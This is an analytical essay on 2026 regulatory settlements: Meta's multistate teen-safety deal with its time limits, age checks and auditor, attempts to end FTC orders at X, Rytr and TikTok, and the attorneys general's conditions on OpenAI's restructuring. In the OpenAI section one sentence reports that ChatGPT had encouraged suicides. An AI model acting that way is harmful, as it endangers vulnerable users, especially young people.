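Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and 29 of them went to trial on 18 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes the trial as a bellwether, or test case, involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

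The states claimed that Meta had broken state consumer laws by deceiving the public about the dangers of its apps. They also claimed that it had collected data from children under 13 in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires a parent's consent. Education Week (2026) reported that the states wanted around $200 billion.

Meta had already lost similar cases that year, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). In March, a New Mexico jury in a case about harm to teenagers found 75,000 violations of state consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group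 that campaigns on children and technology, thought Meta also feared what more internal documents and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony would reveal. Meta and the states settled in the second week of the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified.

A judge can approve a consent judgment that is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and does not violate the law or public policy. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the state attorneys general and Meta argued in about a page that the settlement met this standard. They said experienced lawyers had negotiated for more than two years and that the terms directly addressed the alleged violations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pressed the lawyers on the details at a hearing and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

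The original deadline for responses on the docket was 9 September. Critics of this settlement had only a few hours to object, whereas Judge Kelly's nine-month review of the 2019 settlement had given consumer groups time to do so.

### Why the payment is "up to" $17 billion

Counts of the parties differ because the settlement covers more states than the lawsuit did. It adds 18 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands to the 29 states in the federal case, for a total of 51 attorneys general. Texas reached a separate deal worth more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Reports that include Texas give totals of 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico had not joined.

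The settlement agreement divides the money for the 51 jurisdictions as follows:

| Payment | Total | When Meta owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed yearly instalments | $11.66 billion | In every case |
| Claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | In every case |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | In every case |
| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rival companies accept similar duties |

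The minimum is therefore about $12.2 billion and the maximum about $17.2 billion. Most press reports gave $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, which exclude the states' costs.

The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year for all the jurisdictions together. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it takes in a year's instalments in less than two days. The required product changes could easily cost Meta more than the payments, because teenagers who spend less time on the apps see fewer ads.

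The $459 million payment over users' data settles state complaints arising from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Forty-eight jurisdictions share the payment. Eight weeks later, New Mexico alone won $25 billion over Facebook's privacy statements.

### Limits on teenagers' use

By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. After that, the apps lock until midnight. They also lock every night from midnight to 6 a.m. A teenager can choose stricter limits, but only a supervising parent can loosen them.

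Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. A 15-year-old who spends 70 minutes on Instagram and 50 on Facebook has used up the day's allowance, but can still message friends or watch a 25-minute video. Meta must not suggest doing either. Meta must also use clues such as phone numbers and device identifiers to look for accounts that belong to the same teenager, and apply one limit to all of them, so opening a second account should not give the teenager extra time.

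PPC Land points out that the exemption for long videos gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards them in other ways. The exemption doesn't cover compilations of short clips or videos padded with silence or a still image, which at least rules out the easiest workarounds.

Other defaults limit interruptions and comparison with other people. Meta must mute teenagers' notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for security alerts. It must hide the number of likes from teenagers unless a parent decides otherwise. It must also stop them from applying filters that change a face in ways only surgery or extreme make-up could achieve, but it can still allow other filters, such as one that turns someone into a cat.

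Most of the product changes are due six months after the settlement took effect on 27 August 2026, but some have their own deadlines.

| Duty | Deadline | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit and night-time block | Late February 2027 | An outside auditor's review, with yearly data on how well Meta matches a teenager's accounts |
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Late December 2026 | Data on how the pauses perform among heavy users |
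| Option of a chronological feed from friends and followed accounts | Late December 2026 | The auditor's review of whether Meta offers the option clearly and repeats the offer every 90 days |
| Age checks for all users | August 2027, with stricter limits for Meta's own methods a year later | Yearly tests by an accredited outside firm against maximum error rates |
| Methods for finding children under 13 | Late February 2027, with a trained model running on all accounts by August 2028 | Yearly figures for removed accounts, compared with a target |

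Meta must also design its reporting system so that teenagers who report harmful content in English or Spanish get a decision within six hours at least 90 percent of the time. An auditor can check this by comparing the time of each report with the time of the decision.

The pauses are harder to judge. Meta has to give the auditor separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day, but it does not have to reduce their use by any set amount. Under the agreement, Meta is presumed to have complied if it assessed the results, considered changes and documented its decision, even if it decided to change nothing. The FTC's 2020 order took much the same approach to privacy risks. Promising a set reduction would be risky for Meta because it cannot control what teenagers do, but the agreement could have required it to test several designs and use the most effective one.

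### Age checks and their error rates

The default settings for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. By August 2027, Meta must apply at least one method of checking age to every user in the settling states. It can license a commercial method or build its own.

The accuracy targets limit the share of real 13-to-17-year-olds whom Meta wrongly classes as adults. For a commercial method, the maximum is 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15 and 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Meta's own methods can start at 7 and 14 percent, but must reach 5 and 10 percent by August 2028. If Meta used its own method on 100,000 users aged 17, it could treat 14,000 of them as adults, with no daily limit, in the first year and still meet the target.

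Like the housing targets, these are fixed numbers that an outsider can check, but they do not count adults wrongly classed as teenagers. A system that labelled everyone a teenager would therefore have an error rate of zero. Meta is unlikely to go that far, because it would lose advertising revenue, but it can meet a strict target by treating more young-looking adults as minors. New users whose age Meta has not assessed after 14 days get the teenage settings whatever age they gave, as does anyone who refuses an extra check.

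Meta must limit users to three completed attempts per age-check method in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years. The caps make it harder for a teenager to keep trying until the software makes a mistake, but they also give an adult who gets the wrong result few chances to correct it.

Meta must build a model that finds accounts belonging to children under 13, and after the first year it must set a target for how many it will remove. The government negotiated the housing targets with Meta, but Meta sets this one itself and could choose a number that is easy to meet. The main protection against that is the auditor, who tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why and describe how it will change the model.

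### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Meta and a bipartisan committee of six attorney general offices choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. This gives the states more say than the FTC had over Facebook's assessors. The auditor is also closer to a monitor than those assessors were, with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, except legally privileged material. It can also take its concerns to the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta can challenge the auditor's costs as excessive, which gives it some influence over how much work the auditor does.

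The auditor reports once a year. Meta gets 30 days to comment on each draft, and in the final version the auditor must identify any material gaps and state whether Meta has fixed them. The auditor must also publish a summary without confidential information, including its recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. This gives the public much more than PwC's redacted assessment did in 2017, though less than Guidehouse's full results on housing ads.

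If the auditor finds a gap, Meta has 30 days to write a plan to correct it and 90 days to get the auditor's approval and start work. A state can also ask a judge to enforce the judgment, and Meta risks contempt if it disobeys. PPC Land's detailed account of the agreement lists no fixed fine for a breach, so the penalty would depend largely on the judge.

Most of Meta's duties last until August 2036, but the auditor's term ends 120 days after its fifth yearly report, which should be in 2032. For about four years after that, the states would have to rely on Meta, complaints and their own investigations to check compliance. The daily limit and night-time block could end by early 2032, because they last only five years unless rival companies adopt similar ones.

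The agreement is weakest on deception, which was the basis of the FTC's cases. It bars Meta from making misleading statements about how well its teen safety features work, but the auditor does not review those statements. The states can enforce the ban only if a majority of the six-office committee agrees and gives Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction. The ban on misrepresentation in the FTC's 2012 order had no such conditions. The states can presumably still bring a new case under their ordinary consumer laws.

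None of the deadlines in the table had arrived by early December 2026. Meta's first payments were due by 26 September and the choice of an auditor by 26 October, but the public will not see an auditor's summary until late 2027 at the earliest. EPIC notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the settlement also leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place. EPIC wanted more done about the underlying use of data, which the FTC's stalled proposal on minors' data would have restricted.

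### Terms that depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

The agreement becomes stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all adopt equivalent limits. Otherwise, a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok and might spend just as long scrolling, and Meta would lose the user. Each of the three companies can meet this condition by signing a binding commitment, coming under a law that requires the limits, or adopting them voluntarily with an auditor's certification. Each also needs age checks at least as strict as Meta's and five years of outside audits.

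If all three do this, the night-time block on Meta's apps will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and teenagers will get only one hour a day on each app, with the combined limit staying at two hours. The one-hour limit would halve the daily allowance of a teenager who uses only Instagram, but would not reduce it for one who divides two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook. The time limits could also last for the full ten years instead of five.

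The extra $5 billion has a further condition. Any of the three companies with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the state at least as much as Meta's extra payments to it. States can meet this condition as a group. If a state never meets it, Meta keeps that state's extra payments.

Meta is in effect offering the states $5 billion to put its competitors under the same limits. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said "this framework will only work if all our peers join us", and the company publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to follow, according to The Journal. Mahoney is probably right that limits on one company's apps will achieve less than limits on every company's apps. But the states now have a financial reason to want Meta's terms applied to all companies, even if they come to think other terms would protect teenagers better.

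A state's deals with Meta's rivals can also loosen the terms. If a state gives TikTok, YouTube or Snap an easier deal on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must adjust Meta's terms so that Meta is no worse off in comparison, which could weaken teenagers' protection on Instagram in that state. If Meta grants another state stricter time limits before late August 2028, the settling states get them too within 30 days. These clauses avoid the kind of dispute that has delayed the FTC's proposal since 2023, because the parties agreed in advance what would change the terms.

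### From Teen Accounts to a court judgment

Meta described the settlement as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", and part of it does build on earlier measures. In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which gave users under 18 stricter settings by default, and Meta extended them to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. In October 2025 the company aligned what teenagers see on Instagram with the PG-13 film rating.

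Meta must now keep its default content settings for teenagers, its rules against bullying and its efforts to interrupt repeated exposure to sensitive subjects such as dieting. This part of the agreement adds little new protection, but it binds Meta to measures it had adopted voluntarily and could have dropped. Facebook has until late February 2027 to match Instagram.

Meta's position on feeds changed more. In November 2025 it sued California's attorney general to block the state's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Nine months later it agreed with the same attorney general to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation. This conceded little, because the personalised feed remains the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change their default settings and that many dislike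 chronological feeds. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people they see.

Meta also announced that it would set up an independent foundation for social media research and share data with it from users who consented. PPC Land found no such foundation in the agreement or the judgment, a surprising omission in a case about what Meta knew and did not tell the public. Meta must give the auditor data and document some of its own assessments, but the foundation is only a promise. If Meta abandons it, the states will find it hard to act unless they can show that the announcement was deceptive when Meta made it.

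### Does Meta's consent answer the free-speech objection?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the settlement. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) objects that adults as well as minors must go through age estimation, which the EFF considers a threat to their rights. Only a parent can loosen a teenager's restrictions, and the parent then receives a good deal of information about the teenager's online life. Greene also fears that attorneys general will be able to police Meta's rules on "age inappropriate content", which Meta has had trouble applying.

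A company cannot find the teenagers among its users without also estimating the ages of adults. The agreement limits the effect on privacy by requiring Meta, with some exceptions, to delete data it collects only for age checks once it no longer needs them. But adults who want to use Instagram without an age check have to accept a teenager's settings, and the error-rate targets do not protect adults from mistakes.

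The information given to parents is easier to limit. Supervising parents can see the usernames of everyone who messages their child, and get a daily notice when the child first communicates with an adult. This could reveal a grooming attempt, but also that a gay teenager has contacted a support group. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, worried that the duty to restrict sexual content could lead to censorship of LGBTQ+ and reproductive health topics.

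Supporters answer that the settlement delivers protections now. The states had already spent almost three years in court, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, emphasised that Meta must make the changes "within months". Grosshans said the deal was not perfect but contained much of what Common Sense Media had campaigned for, including safe default settings, time limits and some independent oversight. She would still have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear the evidence.

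Other critics, including in an article published by Lawfare, argue that the states used the settlement to win concessions that would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them, according to Jackson. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech as well as to publish it, so a law that locked 17-year-olds out of a news feed at midnight would at least face a serious challenge.

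It would not necessarily fail. Jackson reports that challenges to similar state laws have had mixed results so far. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, and a New Mexico court ordered Meta to limit minors to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day). Among the terms, muting notifications during school hours is much easier to defend than letting officials enforce rules about which subjects are inappropriate for teenagers.

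Ruane thinks the settlement largely closes the constitutional question because Meta agreed to the terms. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, said, "Private parties can do what they want." This is a good argument as far as Meta's own rights are concerned. Meta could have imposed all these limits voluntarily, and a company can give up a constitutional defence to end a lawsuit, just as it gives up its right to a trial.

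But the states are not private parties, and Meta cannot give up its users' rights. In the Cleveland firefighters' case, the Supreme Court similarly said that a settlement cannot dispose of the claims of people who did not agree to it. The states were also seeking around $200 billion, so Meta's consent was hardly a free choice to redesign its apps. If officials can get a platform to restrict lawful speech by threatening a large enough penalty, users' First Amendment protection depends on whether the platform is willing to fight the case.

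Users may have no practical way to raise this. Ruane said it was unclear whether even people the settlement directly censors could stop or change it. Once Meta settled, neither side had a reason to argue against the terms, and the judge approved them before anyone else had much chance to. Waiting for the original September deadline would have delayed the states by two weeks at most, and groups such as EFF could have used that time to ask the judge to examine the age checks and content rules separately from the rest.

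A settlement also binds only the company that agrees to it. TikTok, YouTube and Snap have not agreed to Meta's limits, and one way to impose those limits on them is to pass a law. Any of them could then challenge that law in court with the constitutional arguments that Meta gave up.

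## Attempts to end orders early at X, Rytr and TikTok

Meta has argued for years that the FTC cannot tighten an order without the company's consent. Other companies want their orders to end early, and who can release them depends mostly on who issued the order. The FTC can set aside its own administrative order, but only a judge can end a consent decree early, even if the government and the company both want to end it.

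| Order | Who wanted to end it | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 | The company, against the government's wishes | A federal judge | Refused in November 2023 |
| Rytr, 2025 | The FTC | The FTC | Set aside in December 2025 |
| X, 2026 | The company | The FTC | No public decision by early December 2026 |
| TikTok, 2026 | The Justice Department, with the company's consent | A federal judge | Refused in September 2026 |

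### X goes to court

Twitter, as X was called until 2023, came under its first FTC order in 2011, after hackers broke into its systems. The order prohibited it from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. In May 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had violated this order from at least May 2013 to September 2019. The company had told users that it collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, without disclosing that it also used them to target advertising. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023). As in Facebook's 2019 settlement, a court entered a short stipulated order in which the company consented to a new FTC order, which runs until 2042.

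The order required Twitter to have a privacy and security programme by November 2022 and to get regular reports from an independent assessor, under much the same rules on evidence as Facebook's 2020 order. Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022 and ordered at least five rounds of job cuts, which affected the team responsible for security and compliance. By X's count, the FTC sent three demand letters in the five months before the purchase and 17 after it. The later letters contained more than 200 separate demands, and after the purchase the agency also sought to question Musk under oath.

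In July 2023 X asked the court to end or change the order. In its motion, quoted by Fortune (2023), X called the order a "misfit" and complained that the FTC's investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias".

X's best evidence was the testimony of David Roque, a partner at EY. He said that before EY had tested anything, FTC staff suggested they expected it to find deficiencies. If that is accurate, the staff made a serious mistake, because pressure from a regulator can compromise an assessor as easily as pressure from a client.

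But Roque gave other reasons for EY's decision to resign. EY had planned to start work at X in January 2023. X said it lacked the staff to support this and eventually offered 15 March, which EY thought was too late to test all the controls. So many people had left X that EY also wondered whether the company would still have an executive who could vouch for the programme.

### The Rufo test

Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court release a party from a judgment if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable", meaning that continued enforcement would be unfair. The Supreme Court applied this rule to consent decrees in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with a single cell for each person awaiting trial. The number of detainees then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two people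 in some cells. The lower courts refused under an older rule that required proof of a "grievous wrong". The Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test and sent the case back.

Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to change a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. If it relies on new facts, it must also show that they make the decree more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public interest. The proposed change must be "suitably tailored" to the problem. Overcrowding might justify shared cells, for example, but not abandoning the new jail. A party usually cannot rely on events it expected when it signed the decree.

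X argued that the FTC's new approach to enforcement was the changed circumstance. In its *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), the government replied, among other things, that X's proposal was not suitably tailored. That seems right, because if the FTC was sending too many demands, the obvious remedy was to limit them, but X wanted to end the whole order. The change of owner would not have helped X's case much either, because Musk had signed the agreement to buy Twitter in April 2022, a month before the company accepted the order.

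Judge Thomas Hixson set out the *Rufo* test but did not need to apply it. On 16 November 2023, he ruled that the duties X wanted to escape came from the FTC's order, and that a court can modify only its own orders. The court's stipulated order required Twitter to consent to the FTC's terms but mostly did not require it to comply with them. Hixson wrote that the FTC order would still bind X even if he "completely vaporized" the stipulated order. He also refused to stop the FTC from questioning Musk.

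Judge Kelly reached the same conclusion about Meta's very similar papers eleven days later, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in 2025. The reversal does not bind courts in California, and it relied heavily on what Kelly had written when he approved Facebook's settlement. Twitter's stipulated order took one day to approve, so there was probably no comparable explanation.

X lost, but it gained some protection from contempt. Its lawyers had said at the hearing that this was what it really wanted. Hixson responded in a footnote that he could enforce only the literal terms of the stipulated order. On that view, X could not be in contempt of court for breaking most of its privacy duties, although the government could still sue for civil penalties.

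### The FTC drops its order against Rytr

Hixson's ruling meant that X would have to ask the FTC to release it from its order. In December 2025 the agency showed that it can drop an order quickly when the commissioners want to.

Rytr sells AI writing software that included a feature for drafting testimonials and reviews. The FTC brought a case against the company in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, which Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes as a group of actions against five companies. The agency alleged that the feature could turn a little input into a detailed review containing specifics the user never supplied. It concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering such a service.

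In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to speed up AI development. In it, the administration told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation" (Inside Privacy, *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*). The FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order, on 22 December 2025, was its first action under this instruction. Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only sitting members of a commission that normally has five, made the decision (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, 2025).

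The FTC set aside the Rytr order mainly because it found that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a product unfair.

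The commissioners' general point is sensible, since people can also write fake reviews with a word processor. The best answer to it is that the 2024 complaint targeted one feature of Rytr's software. Software that makes up a customer's experience of a product has few honest uses, and Rytr could have kept selling its other writing tools under the order. But the complaint was weaker on harm, since a feature's likely use is not evidence that anyone bought something because of a fake review.

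I find the way the order ended more troubling than the result. The FTC canceled it about a year after making it final, without relying on any new facts about Rytr. The main changes were in the White House and at the Commission, where Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024, was now chairman. An agency should be able to correct a legal mistake, and the statute allows it to act in the public interest. But the statute gives only the company a right to appeal, and Rytr had no reason to use it. If a new majority can cancel an order because it disagrees with the previous majority, a twenty-year order may end after the next election.

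The decision also affects which safety duties the FTC is likely to impose on AI developers. According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), the commissioners wanted to rule out cases that depend mainly on speculation about what users might do with a product. That would make it hard for the FTC to order a developer to guard against misuse of a model before anyone has misused it. The FTC would have a stronger case against a developer that lied about its own testing.

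The Action Plan has not led the FTC to loosen every order that involves AI. In April 2026, the government was still defending the proposal to tighten Meta's order.

### X tries the FTC

In May 2026, X Corp. filed a *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside*, which asks the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or at least change it. The FTC (2026) summarised the company's reasons when it invited public comments in June. X argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, and that it has since built a "world-class" privacy programme. It also says the order costs it millions of dollars and repeats requirements that other laws already impose. If the FTC will not cancel the order, X wants it to expire at the end of 2026, sixteen years early.

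X also claims that the order blocks its work on AI. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) notes that Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless trains on American users' posts by default. The order could still delay or prevent other uses of data, but X would need to show which ones.

Twelve states led by Iowa support the petition, and privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). A coalition that includes EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the order to run for the full term the company negotiated. Three senators made a similar argument in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, noting that the Commission had approved the 2022 order unanimously and that its two Republican members had called it an "excellent settlement".

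The change of owner is a poor reason to release X. Musk bought the company when the order was already in place and could take its cost into account. If a sale were enough to end an order, any company could get rid of one by finding a buyer. Staff turnover is also a poor reason, because most employees will leave over the twenty years of an order anyway.

X has a better case when it argues that the order is costly and duplicates other laws. If another law already requires the same safeguard, a second set of reports may achieve little. But X would have to show this for each duty, and some duties would probably remain. For example, a general privacy law might require a company to protect phone numbers without requiring an outside assessor to check that it does.

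The FTC can also check X's description of its privacy programme against the assessor's reports. If several reports in a row have found no serious gaps, X has a good argument for lighter supervision. The FTC should publish as much of the reports as it can before it decides, so that people outside the agency can also judge X's description.

The Commission's 120-day deadline should have passed in mid-September, but the FTC does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

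### A judge keeps TikTok's decree

The FTC could not have released TikTok on its own, because the order against TikTok is a consent decree. It dates from a 2019 case against Musical.ly, a video app that the Chinese company ByteDance had bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok. The government alleged that Musical.ly collected children's data without the parental consent that COPPA requires, even though it had received thousands of complaints from parents and knew that many users were under 13. Musical.ly paid $5.7 million, then the FTC's largest civil penalty in a children's privacy case, according to JURIST's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children’s privacy* (2026).

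The decree also required the company to delete children's data and permanently barred it from violating the rules under COPPA. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million*, which relied on the version the parties proposed to the court, the company had to keep compliance records and report changes to its corporate structure for ten years, until March 2029. The government's power to monitor compliance had no end date.

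In August 2024 the government sued TikTok and ByteDance. It alleged that while the decree was in force, the companies knowingly let children under 13 open ordinary accounts and often failed to delete children's data when parents asked. It also alleged that human reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child, according to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

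The parties announced a $400 million settlement on 21 August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only when a court vacated the 2019 decree. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, said the settlement placed no new duties on TikTok, and its director told MLex (2026) that the company had "bought its way out of protecting children's privacy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Justice Department said TikTok had strengthened its safeguards since 2024, including age controls and tools for parents.

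*A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that either the government negotiated the last $100 million as a bonus for itself or TikTok agreed to pay it to be free of supervision. ComplexDiscovery cautions that the parties never said what each part of the payment was for. On either reading, the government stood to receive $100 million if its argument that the decree was no longer necessary succeeded. The government's 28-page motion to vacate the decree did not mention the amount.

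The motion relied mainly on TikTok's new ownership. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 percent. The government called the new company a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed" and argued that it should not remain bound by a decree about the conduct of a foreign-owned business between 2014 and 2018.

A TikTok employee also described the company's current safeguards in a sworn declaration. TikTok now requires every user to enter a date of birth. Its software scans profiles, captions and direct messages for signs of younger children, and two levels of human reviewers check the accounts it flags. The government added that COPPA would still apply to TikTok without the decree.

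Because the two sides agreed, the government wanted the judge to apply the lenient standard from *SEC v. Randolph* and grant the request unless it was "unfair, inadequate or unreasonable". The government claimed that it also met the stricter *Rufo* standard, if he preferred to apply that. It further argued that the executive branch sets enforcement priorities and that a court should not second-guess them.

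Judge George Wu was not persuaded in his tentative ruling of 18 September. He wrote that, without more details, he could not tell whether there was "a durable remedy", meaning one likely to last without supervision, or whether ending the decree was "suitably tailored to the asserted change in circumstance" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). The phrase about tailoring comes from *Rufo*, which suggests he did not accept the government's more lenient standard.

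At a hearing on 21 September, Wu said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked him to, and that the department had given him no information about why he should. Law360 covered the hearing under the headline *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that Wu had rejected the $400 million settlement, while Shepardson had described the tentative ruling as rejecting one part. Before the hearing, PPC Land expected the government to keep the first $300 million if it lost. The parties do not appear to have announced a revised deal or a new motion by early December, so the 2019 decree remains in force.

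Wu was right to want more evidence. A new owner may run TikTok better, but the change of ownership does not show how many young children still use the app. As PPC Land points out, the employee's declaration contained no estimate of how many users under 13 remained or how often the age checks were wrong. TikTok could have supplied these figures, and an outside firm could have tested them. The government had also accused TikTok two years earlier of breaking the decree it now wanted to cancel, and it had never proved or withdrawn the accusation.

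The decree's remaining duties are also fairly light, so TikTok would struggle to show that they had become too onerous. The case for keeping them is weaker too, because the decree mostly requires TikTok to obey a law that already applies to it. The decree's main advantage is the threat of contempt, which is worth keeping until 2029 given TikTok's record.

### When release makes sense

Some orders stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. X will have spent 31 years under FTC supervision if its current order runs to 2042, longer than most social networks are likely to exist. Some duties will become pointless as products and laws change, and a company that has really improved should not have to carry them out forever. Supervision also takes up the regulator's time, which might be better spent on a company that nobody is supervising.

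Twitter's own history is the best argument for long orders. The company broke its 2011 order for at least six years, and the government did not bring a case until 2022. If Twitter had asked for early release in 2018, its record would have looked clean because nobody had yet accused it of a breach. A lack of accusations can mean that a company is complying or that its regulator has not looked closely enough.

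Release should therefore depend on a fresh test of the company's conduct. An order could provide for this from the start, for example by allowing the company to apply for release after ten years if its last three assessments found no material gaps and an outside firm that had never worked for the company confirmed the result. The company would then have a reason to invest in compliance, and a new owner or a new administration would not be enough to end the order.

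Someone should also argue against ending an order early when the company and the government agree to end it. The FTC invited comments on X's petition, and a judge can ask a group such as Fairplay to respond to a joint request. Hearing the opposing case matters more if X succeeds. In *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, Swift (2026) expects that other large technology companies would then ask for the same treatment, and that the FTC would face calls to shorten its standard term. A shorter standard term would be easier to defend than case-by-case release, because the commissioners would have to choose it before they knew which company would benefit.

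## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI accepted its conditions because it wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. X, Rytr and TikTok, by contrast, came under orders after the government accused them of breaking the law. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Under the conditions, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing an AI model, a power that Facebook's privacy committee does not have over Facebook's products.

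### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. Its certificate of incorporation declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its assets. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and kept control of the business.

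A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for misusing its assets, so state attorneys general act for the people it is supposed to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state charities law that also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI did. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) explains this coverage.

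Delaware rarely intervenes this way, and its interventions usually involve nonprofit hospitals, a spokesperson for Jennings said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Jennings hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help with the talks.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 deal

Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024, after reports that it planned to become a for-profit company. She asked to review any such deal "prior to its consummation", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024).

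That December, OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special say over safety, and would have paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the company.

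After talks with both offices and a public campaign against this plan, OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. In September the two attorneys general wrote to the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Their letter followed reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes their warning that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement.

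Under the final structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits.

### The committee's power to stop a release

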